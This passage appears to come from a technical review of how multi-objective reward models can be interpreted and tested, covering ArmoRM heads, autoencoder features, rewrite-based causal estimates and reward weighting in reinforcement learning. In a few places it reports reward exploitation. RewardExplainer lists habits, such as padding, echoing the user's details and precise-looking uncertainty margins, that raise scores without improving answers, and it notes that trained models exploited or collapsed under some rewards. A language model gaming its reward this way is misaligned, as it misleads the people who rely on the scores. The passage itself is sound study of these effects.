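Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token and wᵢ is its learned weight, which can be positive or negative. The weights and the lower half of the language model were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, while the autoencoder was kept frozen.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features based on passages that activate them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful actions and advice has −0.00088. In the four examples they discuss, the sign of the weight fits the description.

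#### Present features that the score ignores

In this design too, a feature can be present without being used. The autoencoder learned its features to reconstruct general text, and that training does not select for features that matter to people's preferences. Preference training can then give a clearly interpretable feature a weight near zero, just as ArmoRM's gate can with an accurate head. Some features are also almost never active, so they are barely present.

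A feature's weight is easier to interpret than a gate weight in one respect, because it is the same for every prompt. But a large weight doesn't guarantee much influence. Suppose two features are equally strong whenever they are active. One has a weight of 0.0008 and is active in one response in a thousand, and the other has a weight of 0.0002 and is active in half of all responses. The second has about four times as much influence, measured as weight times standard deviation, although the first may determine the outcome of the rare comparisons in which it is active.

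A researcher can again remove a component in two ways. If they zero a feature after the autoencoder has picked the 192 strongest, the score loses only that feature's term. If they zero it before that step, the next strongest feature takes its place and adds its own term.

The feature names also need checking. One passage listed for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions, and one listed for a feature described as derogatory and offensive is a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar. Because the layers below the frozen autoencoder changed during preference training, a feature may also respond to different inputs than it did when the autoencoder learned it. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by waiting until after preference training to name the features, but GPT-4o's descriptions can still be wrong.

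#### Changing one feature's weight

Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a safety feature to test whether the score uses it. They found the feature most associated with the safer response in safety pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of rewards for all other responses barely changed.

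This shows that the feature is active in many good responses to safety prompts and that its weight affects their rewards. It doesn't show how much the original model relied on the feature, because multiplying a weight by a large enough constant makes any active feature important. Setting the weight to zero and counting how many preference pairs reverse would measure that. The comparison group also mixes rejected responses to safety prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt. The preferred safety responses have to score higher than the rejected ones, but if the rewards of the rejected ones rose as well, the overall distribution might hide it.

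Zhang and colleagues also tested the autoencoder as a whole by replacing the pretrained one with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. The model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5. Pretraining therefore improves accuracy, but most of the accuracy evidently doesn't require the pretrained features. The comparison also doesn't identify which of the 65,536 features the score depends on.

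## Tests that alter the response

A head has label validity if it responds to the attribute it is named after. To test this, a researcher has to change the response and leave the model unchanged. Holding the safety head's output constant can show that the score depends on that head, but not that safer responses score higher, because the head may respond to something other than safety.

"The safety head moves the score" and "safety moves the score" are therefore separate claims, and all four combinations are possible:

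| Safety head moves the score | Safety moves the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The head has a coefficient of 0.80 and gives low ratings to answers that could do harm. |
| Yes | No | The head has the same coefficient but responds only to apologies. Adding "I'm sorry" to dangerous instructions raises the score, and taking out the danger doesn't. |
| No | Yes | The gate gives the safety head almost no weight, but the helpfulness head gives low ratings to advice that would injure the user. |
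| No | No | The gate gives the safety head almost no weight, and no other head responds to danger. |

Ablating the safety head does not reliably show whether the model takes danger into account. If the head responds only to apologies, ablating it reverses many rankings even though the model ignores danger. If the helpfulness head penalises danger, the model still takes danger into account after the safety head is ablated, so almost no rankings reverse.

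A head can predict held-out ratings accurately without measuring the attribute it is labeled with. Suppose most safe responses in the data contain an apology and most unsafe ones don't. A head that detects apologies would then predict safety ratings well, so it would count as present even though its "safety" label is wrong.

### A code head on a question about synonyms

Wang and colleagues say that ArmoRM's gate selects the most suitable objectives for the context. The model card's example looks like a counterexample, because code complexity has the largest coefficient, 0.199, on a request for synonyms of "beautiful".

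For the same answer, RLHFlow lists the predictions of the five HelpSteer heads next to the human ratings. The heads predict 2.8 for helpfulness (the annotators gave 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). All five predictions are within about 0.7 points of the human ratings. There is no such check for the code complexity head, because its ratings come from a dataset of coding tasks. Its output for a list of adjectives is an extrapolation, and it is unclear what the correct value would be.

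Several explanations fit the large coefficient, and each predicts something different:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Outside coding, the head responds to something broader, such as detail or polish. | Better wording raises the head's output although the answer contains no code. |
| The output hardly differs between answers to this prompt, so the weight mainly shrinks the score gaps. | The output has a very small standard deviation over many answers. |
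| Another head carries the same information, and training divided the weight arbitrarily. | The two outputs correlate closely, and gates trained from other random starting points divide the weight differently. |
| The gate generalised badly from other prompts. | Rewording the question changes the coefficient a great deal. |
| The label is accurate, and the model favours complex code even here. | Adding a code snippet to the list of synonyms raises the output and the score. |

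More than one of these can be true. The first two seem the most plausible, because a linear head trained only on answers to coding tasks still outputs a number for any other text, and nothing in its training ties that number to code. The difference between those two matters. If two otherwise tied answers differ by 0.05 on this head, their scores differ by 0.01, which at a β of 100 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning. If they differ by only 0.001, the head has almost no effect, even though it has the largest coefficient.

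### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

In a counterfactual test, a researcher edits one attribute of a response, changes as little else as possible, and scores both versions. The prompt is the same, so the change in score is the sum of the changes in the heads' outputs, each multiplied by its effective coefficient.

The researcher can then compare how much the matching head changes, how much the score changes, and how much of the score change comes through that head. Suppose an answer to the cooking question in the example model gives the wrong oven temperature, and an edit corrects it. The correctness output rises by 0.10 and the helpfulness output by 0.06, so the score rises by 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.029. On this evidence, the correctness label is valid and correctness affects the score. But only 0.005 of the 0.029 comes through the correctness head, so a researcher who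 looked at that head alone would underestimate the effect of the factual error almost sixfold.

Repeating this test with edits for each attribute produces a grid with one row per edit and one column per head. If the labels are valid, each edit clearly changes the score from the head for that attribute. If the heads are also specific, the edit changes other heads' scores only where the attributes are related, as correctness and helpfulness are. Edits that should not change any score, such as replacing a word with an exact synonym, show how much the scores vary anyway.

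A wrong oven temperature is easy to correct without changing the rest of a response, but most attributes are harder to change in isolation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal counterfactual, in which only one attribute changes, intractable for text and approximates it with rewrites by a language model. These rewrites are easy to produce, but they tend to change other attributes as well.

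### Why a single rewrite is biased

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to correct for these unwanted changes. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. It estimates how much a reward model's score would change, on average, if an attribute went from absent (W = 0) to present (W = 1) and nothing else changed:

average treatment effect = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

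Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the attribute. The difference in their rewards can be averaged over all responses, only those that originally had the attribute, or only those that lacked it. The last two averages may differ, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may not lower the reward as much as making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

The simplest estimate of an attribute's effect on the score compares the average scores of responses with and without it. This comparison measures correlation rather than causal effect. If longer responses in the dataset also happen to be more helpful, a model whose score depends only on length will seem to reward helpfulness.

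Rewriting each response removes that problem but introduces another. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the target attribute, but it also corrected typos, removed stray HTML tags and tidied the formatting. If the reward model scores tidy text higher, the difference in reward between the original and the rewrite partly reflects these corrections.

Suppose extra length adds 0.01 to the reward and the rewriter's tidying adds 0.02. Lengthening a short original then raises the reward by 0.03, so length seems to be worth 0.03. Shortening a long original loses 0.01 for length but gains 0.02 for tidying, so the shorter version scores 0.01 higher and length seems to be worth −0.01. If half the originals are short and half are long, the average estimate is 0.01, which is correct only because the errors cancel. If 80% are short, the average is 0.022.

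### Rewriting twice

To measure the effect of length, RATE has a language model rewrite a short response to be longer, then rewrite the result to be shorter again. It compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and does not score the original. The language model tidies the text in both rewrites, so the effect of tidying on the score cancels out.

The proof treats a response as a function of three things: the target attribute W, the attributes Z that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic), and the attributes ξ that it may disturb (such as punctuation). It rests on two assumptions:

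- The score is a sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ.
- Each rewrite draws a new ξ at random from the same distribution, whichever way it changes W.

With a tilde marking each new draw, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

[R(1, Z) + E R(ξ̃₂)] − [R(0, Z) + E R(ξ̃₁)] = R(1, Z) − R(0, Z)

The two expectations over ξ are equal, so they cancel and leave the effect of W. If the scores are also bounded and the examples are independent draws that include both values of W, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks as 1/√n.

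#### Tests with known answers

To check this, Reber and colleagues constructed cases in which they knew roughly what the effect should be. In one, they added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel and scored the reviews with FsfairX, a single-score reward model that very probably supplied ArmoRM's backbone. Beginning with a vowel should have no effect on the score. One review with typos scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the number of typos rose, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

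A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier to measure whether length affected its output. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were unrelated at first and coincided in every review by the end. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero. A third test used ArmoRM and about 5,000 HelpSteer responses to estimate the effect of helpfulness, whose true size is unknown. As the researchers made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the simple comparison's estimate grew, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant.

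#### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then tested three models: FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, a model NCSOFT designed to reduce several of FsfairX's biases. The simple comparison gave much larger standardised effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the much-discussed "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. OffsetBias reduced FsfairX's length bias by less than the simple comparison implied, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

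The paper also prints randomly chosen examples with their ArmoRM scores. Eight of them come from ELI5, a collection of questions with plain-language explanations. Averaging those eight gives these estimates of the effect of greater length:

| Original answers | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

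Eight answers are far too few to measure how ArmoRM responds to length, and the individual double-rewrite estimates range from −0.009 to 0.010. However, these eight answers do show that the correction can remove most of an apparent effect.

Length can matter even when its average effect is small. If extra length raises the score by 0.03 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.03 on the other half, the average effect is zero. For a model with a gate, the estimates should be separate for each kind of prompt.

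Reber and colleagues report effects on ArmoRM's final score, not on its 19 heads. The same rewrites could be used to measure both without extra computation, since one pass through the model produces every head's output. Measuring how each edit affects each head would make it possible to find out which of ArmoRM's labels are valid.

### Where double rewriting fails

In RATE, only changes that both rewrites make in the same way cancel out, so a change that comes and goes with the target attribute remains in the estimate. One printed example lists what a degree in criminal justice prepares someone for. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the ArmoRM score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made the text positive again, the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, although the negative version also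 makes a false statement. In another example, the rewrite changed vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices".

The second rewrite may also fail to restore what the first one removed. GPT-4o turned a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety into "There are pills and talking." When told to make that helpful again, it asked for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.117 with a single rewrite and −0.007 with a double rewrite, and the single-rewrite estimate is probably more accurate here. For another response, all three scores are identical, apparently because the rewriter left the text unchanged.

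Some attributes don't apply to every response. Reber and colleagues give the example of a neutral question about folding clothes to be "the same size" or "perfectly square". After two changes of sentiment, these phrases became "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to find such cases, and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout.

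The assumption that the score is a sum of separate effects can also fail. ArmoRM's score is a weighted sum of head outputs, but each output depends on features that a deep network computes from the whole text, so a typo may lower the score more in a formal answer than in a casual one. In that case, RATE measures the attribute's effect in text that GPT-4o has tidied, which may differ from its effect in the original responses.

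Finally, the instruction to the rewriter defines the attribute. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" are different interventions and may have different effects. There is no independent way to establish whether a rewrite is a good counterfactual, and Reber and colleagues accept that this remains a matter of judgement.

### Matched pairs from human ratings

Researchers don't need to rewrite responses if people have already rated existing ones on several attributes. They can select pairs of responses to the same prompt from a dataset such as HelpSteer2, choosing pairs that differ on one rating and agree, or nearly agree, on the others. They then check whether the matching head's output and the score are higher for the response with the higher rating. Suppose two answers to an ordinary prompt differ only in their verbosity ratings, by one grade. If the example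 model's heads reproduce the ratings, the verbosity output differs by 0.2 and the more verbose answer scores 0.045 lower.

Matched pairs are a good check on a head's label because both texts are natural, so no rewriter's habits affect the result, and because people have judged that the attribute differs between them. The pairs must come from data that the head wasn't trained on, because otherwise the test partly measures memory.

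Matched pairs work best for attributes that vary independently. In HelpSteer2, verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, so suitable pairs should be plentiful. Correctness overlaps heavily with helpfulness, and matching on helpfulness leaves only 11% of the variance in correctness. Agreement between annotators suggests that annotation error accounts for about 8% of the total variance in correctness, so much of the difference within a matched pair may be error. Selecting these pairs would then favor cases in which an annotator made a mistake. Such pairs are also unusual, because a response is rarely much more correct than another without also being more helpful.

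Matching controls only for what annotators rated, so two responses with the same five HelpSteer ratings can still differ in tone, formatting, or whether they contain an apology. A matched pair therefore can't isolate an attribute's effect as a perfect rewrite would. Matching and rewriting with a language model fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. HelpSteer has no ratings for safety or honesty, so a researcher testing those heads would have to collect new ratings or rely on rewriting.

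### Explaining one preference at a time

RATE averages over a dataset, while contrastive methods explain why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. Jiang and colleagues introduced such a method in 2024. A language model alters the responses along attributes from a fixed list, and if changing one attribute reverses the preference, that attribute becomes part of the explanation.

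The wording of the edit instructions weakens that inference. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) gives templates in the style of this method. The template for the losing response asks the language model to make it better than the winner by improving it on the chosen attribute. A model told to make an answer better may also improve it in other ways, so if the preference then reverses, the attribute may have had little to do with it.

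In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe in its own words, rather than from a fixed list, what the reward model may have favoured in a pair of responses, such as breaking a procedure into ordered steps. They then test each description with two edits. One adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall. To keep the edits small, a language model first quotes the passages that show the behaviour, and the rewriter edits those. Descriptions that pass both tests become training examples of good explanations, and the rest become examples of bad ones.

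On 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each, both edits had the predicted effect this often:

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method with fixed attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Trained explainer (Qwen3-4B), before feedback | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| The same explainer, after feedback | 48% | 41% | 43% |

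GPT-4o's explanations failed the test nearly two-thirds of the time, and even the trained explainer's failed more than half the time. A fluent explanation of why a reward model preferred a response is evidently poor evidence until someone tests it. The test is lenient in one way, because even a tiny change in the right direction seems to count as a success.

He et al. compare each rewrite with its original, so the bias that RATE corrects may affect their results. If the rewriter also tidies the text, additions will succeed too often and removals too rarely. Additions succeeded more often than removals in 21 of the paper's 24 combinations of method and reward model, which is consistent with that bias. Requiring both edits to succeed partly protects against it.

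Open descriptions can reveal attributes that no head is named after. He and colleagues list six habits that may raise the score RM-Mistral-7B gives an answer without improving the answer, including padding, repeating the user's details back, and attaching precise-looking margins of uncertainty. ArmoRM has a verbosity head that may respond to padding, but none of its 19 heads is named after either of the other two. If ArmoRM also responds to those, it must do so through heads with other labels.

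### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole response instead of editing it. The study used ten reward models, four of which (ArmoRM, two QRM models and URM) predict named attributes. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Because the prompt never changes, every difference between ArmoRM's scores for two tokens comes from the heads.

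Scores generally rose with the positive sentiment of a word, as they should for this question. On average, the models also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher and the difference in sensitivity reversed, though only in half of the models. One ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the other, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both.

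More common words also tended to score higher. This held for all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". None of ArmoRM's heads is named after word frequency, and nobody would want a reward model to favour words just because they are common. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the language models the reward models were built on.

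They also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with a ranking by visitors to a voting website. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and, on average, 6,591st in the models'. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of groups occur disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected examples of preference data, and that the models therefore learn to penalise the names themselves. In a model with named heads, this would be a failure of label validity, because a safety head that gives low ratings to any mention of a group measures something other than safety. Scoring the same words with each head separately would show whether ArmoRM's safety head does this, but the study reports only final scores.

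Scoring every token doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because words such as "love" and "freedom" differ in meaning and sentiment as well. The findings about frequency are therefore correlations across words. One-token answers also differ from the full responses the heads were trained on. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues ran a search algorithm on a small single-score model. The model's highest-scoring single token for the "greatest thing" was "LOVE", at 4.6. The search found that "LIFE." preceded by two asterisks, the usual code for bold text, scored 9.4.

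## Influence through training

The tests described so far examine a finished reward model, but a dimension can also have effects before and after that stage. During reward model training, one head can change the layers that the other heads use. When developers later train a language model on the score, the result depends on the training algorithm as well as each dimension's weight, so increasing a dimension's weight may not improve the language model's responses on that dimension.

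### Heads that share trainable layers

ArmoRM's heads can't change one another through shared layers, because its developers froze the backbone before they fitted the heads. For many other reward models, developers train the backbone and the heads together. Each head's loss then changes the backbone's parameters, and those changes remain even if someone later deletes the head.

Suppose a backbone can pass on only one number, h, which it computes from a response's correctness u and length v. The two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and people's overall ratings equal 0.6u + 0.8v. With a single head for the overall rating, training produces h = 0.6u + 0.8v, which is also the score. Now add a head that predicts correctness and train everything on the sum of the two squared errors. The best compromise is h = 0.894u + 0.447v, and the overall head multiplies this by 0.894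 to give

score = 0.8u + 0.4v

Length used to count a third more than correctness, and it now counts half as much as correctness. But the correctness head has an effective coefficient of zero, and deleting it after training has no effect.

Real backbones pass on thousands of numbers and could represent both properties separately, so the effect may be much smaller. To measure the effect, a researcher has to retrain the reward model on the same data without the extra head's loss and compare the scores, because holding the finished head's output constant can't reveal it.

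*ODIN* (2024) uses this effect by training a quality head and a length head on a shared backbone, then discarding the length head and using only the quality head to reward the language model. If preferences follow 0.6u + 0.8v and the backbone passes on both properties, the length head can account for 0.8v and leave 0.6u to the quality head. Without the length head, the quality head would have learned to favour length.

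This may not be enough to prevent a language model from exploiting the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested ODIN on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data and used a larger reward model to judge the responses. Quality rose modestly with best-of-N sampling but fell during reinforcement learning.

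### Attribute heads that never enter the score

Zhang and colleagues' own design, SMORM, has a preference head and several attribute heads on one trainable backbone. Its loss adds the preference head's Bradley-Terry loss to the attribute heads' squared errors. The preference pairs and attribute ratings can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can score responses with the preference head, the average of the attribute heads, or both. The first option is the relevant one here, because the attribute heads then affect the score only through their effect on the shared layers during training.

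#### The implicit multi-attribute effect

Zhang and colleagues found that language models trained with the preference head alone did about as well as those trained with all the heads. They explain this with a theorem about r_s, the preference head's score, and r_m, the average of the attribute heads. For every response,

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the response. A response with a high preference score therefore can't have an arbitrarily low average attribute rating. The theorem assumes that the feature vectors are bounded in length and vary in every direction, and that the attribute heads, taken together, rate chosen responses at least as high as rejected ones on average. Written out, c is the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in r_m, divided by the average gap in r_s.

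The proof writes r_m as a multiple of r_s plus a remainder. The remainder is bounded because the features are bounded, and ε is that bound. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, on the grounds that both give the preference head the same direction. This is true if the differences between feature vectors are normally distributed, but not in general.

The theorem does not require ε to be small, so the guarantee may be very weak. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, responses with preference scores of 2 and 1 must have average ratings of at least 0 and −0.5. Their averages could still be 0.1 and 0.9, with the higher rating going to the responses with the lower preference score.

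The theorem also doesn't show that the attribute heads improve the shared layers. Its proof assumes fixed features and derives the best linear heads for them, so it would apply equally to attribute heads fitted afterwards on a frozen backbone, where they can't influence the preference head.

According to a second theorem, which does concern the shared layers, joint training lowers the expected squared error of both kinds of head when there is enough data, because every extra set of labels provides more information about the backbone's parameters. The theorem assumes that one set of parameters is ideal for all the heads. In the example with a single number h, no such set exists, and after the correctness head is added, the score explains 80% of the variance in the overall ratings instead of 100%. Zhang and colleagues also found that when the attribute loss had ten times the weight of the preference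 loss, the preference head did slightly worse than one trained alone.

#### The experiments

With equal weights on the two losses, the preference head did better on RewardBench in every comparison with a model trained on preference pairs alone:

| Backbone | Preference pairs | Attribute ratings | Trained alone | Trained with attribute heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 |
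| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork, 80,000 | HelpSteer2 | 65.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 52.9 | 56.4 |

The four comparisons on Gemma and Mistral don't isolate the effect of the attribute heads. Unlike the baselines, the joint models were also trained on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, and the baseline results come from an earlier paper.

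The Llama comparisons are better controlled. In the Skywork comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also occur in the preference data, so the joint model had extra ratings but no extra responses. Its accuracy rose in all four categories of the benchmark. In the comparison that uses UltraFeedback for both heads, nearly all of the gain comes from Reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.7%, which is worse than guessing, to 49.6%, which is about as good as guessing. That gain is weak evidence that the backbone learned anything useful from the attribute heads.

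Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on these rewards. With an ordinary single-head reward, the responses became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With the jointly trained preference head, all five attributes improved. However, the ratings came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which use the same features as the reward that the language model was trained to increase. An independent judge, GPT-4o, preferred the responses of language models trained on the joint reward to those of models trained on the single-head reward in 71% to 76% of comparisons, but the joint models had again been trained on more data.

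#### Helpfulness alone or all five attributes

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found no such benefit from extra heads in a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one reward model to predict all five HelpSteer2 ratings and another to predict only helpfulness. The helpfulness-only model scored higher on RewardBench overall (93.0 to 92.4), although the five-attribute model did better on the Chat Hard category (85.5 to 84.2). They suggest that the five objectives may conflict.

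The difference is small and could have two sources. The five-attribute model was trained on more kinds of ratings, but it also calculated its score differently, as a weighted sum of its outputs. Scoring responses with its helpfulness head alone would separate the effect of training from the effect of the weighted sum.

The same experiments include a clearer case of ratings influencing a model that no longer predicts them. The researchers started training on preference pairs from the helpfulness-only model instead of the original language model. This raised RewardBench scores from 91.5 to 92.7 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and by 1.5 and 1.0 points with two losses that account for how strongly annotators preferred the winning response. The final model returns only a preference score, but the helpfulness ratings still affect its parameters. Some of the improvement may simply come from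 the additional training.

### When more weight makes a dimension worse

Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, a dimension can affect an update only if those responses differ on it. Its influence therefore changes during training as the language model's responses change.

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested whether the weights on reward dimensions affect the result of training. Their language models read a description of a business process and produce a flowchart in a standard notation. A program rates each flowchart from 0 to 1 on three dimensions: syntactic quality (16 rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (15 measures of how easy it is to read) and semantic quality (seven measures of similarity to a reference flowchart). The reward is a weighted sum of these ratings, or −1 if the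 flowchart is invalid.

The researchers chose the weights and wrote the validity check by hand rather than using a learned reward model such as ArmoRM, whose gate learned its weights from preference pairs. The weight of each dimension here is therefore known exactly, and the only uncertainty is how the weights affect training.

Rombach and colleagues used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, with four flowcharts per prompt. They compared equal weights with settings that gave one dimension 60% of the weight and the others 20% each. For Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first fine-tuned on example flowcharts, the results on 105 test descriptions were:

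| Reward | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid flowcharts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% syntactic | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% pragmatic | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% semantic | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

In each case, the emphasised dimension ended up worse than with equal weights. With 60% of the weight on syntax, syntactic quality was even lower than before reinforcement learning.

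The language model had not found a way to exploit the syntax-weighted reward, and training missed a solution that scores much higher on it. If we apply that reward to the test results, counting −1 for each invalid flowchart, the model trained on it averages 0.32, while the model trained with equal weights averages 0.81.

Fine-tuning raised the average reward to −0.39, mostly because the model produced more valid flowcharts. The syntactic rating had 60% of the weight among the three dimensions, but improving syntactic quality by 0.1 adds only 0.06 to a flowchart's reward, while making an invalid flowchart valid adds about 1.7.

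Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one dimension dominates the reward and the four flowcharts hardly differ on it, their ranking is mostly noise. They also point out that the three dimensions describe the same flowchart, so changes aimed at one can damage the others. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how much the flowcharts within a group differed.

#### How much of this is chance

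The researchers implemented the equal-weight reward twice, in separate programs that calculate the same number, and so accidentally tested how much two training runs can differ. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama, one run reached a syntactic quality of 0.869 and the other 0.926. Starting from Llama without fine-tuning, the two runs reached 0.839 and 0.664, although the 0.839 comes from only 39 valid flowcharts.

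The run that reached 0.664 had a pragmatic quality of 0.885 and a semantic quality of 0.546, almost exactly the results of the syntax-weighted run in the table. Equal weights can therefore lead to what looks like the same low-quality state. With one run per setting, it isn't certain that the extra weight on syntax caused the collapse. The statistical tests don't resolve this, because they measure variation between test descriptions, not between training runs. Several runs of each setting would show how often the collapse happens.

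The effect of the weights also depended on the language model. In Llama without fine-tuning, the syntax-weighted reward gave a syntactic quality of 0.769, higher than the equal-weight run that reached 0.664, but only 26 flowcharts were valid. In the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the syntax-weighted reward made no significant difference to syntactic quality. Extra weight on pragmatic quality improved that dimension in Qwen from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered syntactic quality. Extra weight on semantic quality slightly lowered semantic quality itself.

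For Qwen, removing the penalty for invalid flowcharts mattered more than any change of weights. With equal weights and a reward of 0 instead of −1 for invalid output, syntactic quality fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and hardly varied between test descriptions. Qwen had begun to use nearly the same simple structure for every process. This structure was easy to read, with a pragmatic quality of 0.964, but its average over the three dimensions was 0.754, compared with 0.793 for the model trained with the penalty, so training had again led to a solution that scored worse on the qualities it was meant to improve.

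### Declared weights and standardised rewards

Even with fixed weights and reliable ratings, the training algorithm can change how much each reward counts. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models trained on mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing at the same time. Each task has a primary reward for success, such as a correct answer in mathematics, and an auxiliary reward for staying within a reference length. Writing also has an auxiliary reward from a reward model. Every reward has a declared weight of 1.

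The developers wrote a rule that gates the auxiliary rewards by the primary one. If a response's primary reward p is at least 0.5, an auxiliary reward s counts in full. Otherwise it counts as the smaller of s and p, so a wrong answer in mathematics gets no reward for being short. Unlike ArmoRM's learned gate, which depends only on the prompt, this rule depends on the response.

Leng and colleagues trained with GDPO, which standardises each reward before applying the declared weights, so a tiny difference can be decisive. Suppose all eight responses in a group solve a mathematics problem, but one is longer and gets a length reward 0.01 below the others. The primary reward is the same for all eight and contributes nothing. The standard deviation of the length reward is 0.01/√8, and the longer response is 0.01 × 7/8 below the mean, so its standardised reward is −7/√8, or −2.47. A difference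 of 0.5 would give the same standardised reward.

In another group, four responses are correct and get the full reward for length, and four are wrong. Each wrong response gets −0.94 for correctness and −0.94 for length, a total of −1.87. A correct response in the first group is therefore penalized more for being slightly too long than a response in the second group is for being wrong.

An auxiliary reward can also contradict the primary one. A better piece of writing may be longer than a worse one, and if both pass the gate, the length reward can still favour the worse one. By the end of Qwen3-4B's training, more than half of the auxiliary signal on writing, measured by squared standardised rewards, went against the primary reward's ranking.

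#### The same weights with a different algorithm

Dropping the auxiliary rewards altogether raised Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 7.9 points and lowered its average on writing benchmarks by 5.3. Two other language models showed the same pattern.

Leng and colleagues instead kept the declared weights and changed the standardised auxiliary rewards. Their method replaces them with the closest values that satisfy two conditions:

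- A response with a higher primary reward never gets a lower auxiliary value.
- Responses with the maximum primary reward all get the same auxiliary value.

In the group of eight correct answers, the length reward then has no effect. In a group with both right and wrong answers, it still adds to the advantage of the right ones. The table compares this method with GDPO, with all declared weights still at 1:

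| Language model | Mathematics, GDPO | Mathematics, CONCUR | All 15 benchmarks, GDPO | All 15 benchmarks, CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 48.8 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.2 | 56.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

The same weights thus produced average scores four to six points apart. Halving the auxiliary weights under GDPO was less effective, because the length reward still determined the order of the answers whenever all of them were correct.

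The gains on mathematics are easier to trust than those on writing, because the main writing scores come from the same judge model that supplied the training reward. Writing scores also improved under a second judge model, but by less. All the results come from one mixture of tasks, in which four of the five gated auxiliary rewards concern length.

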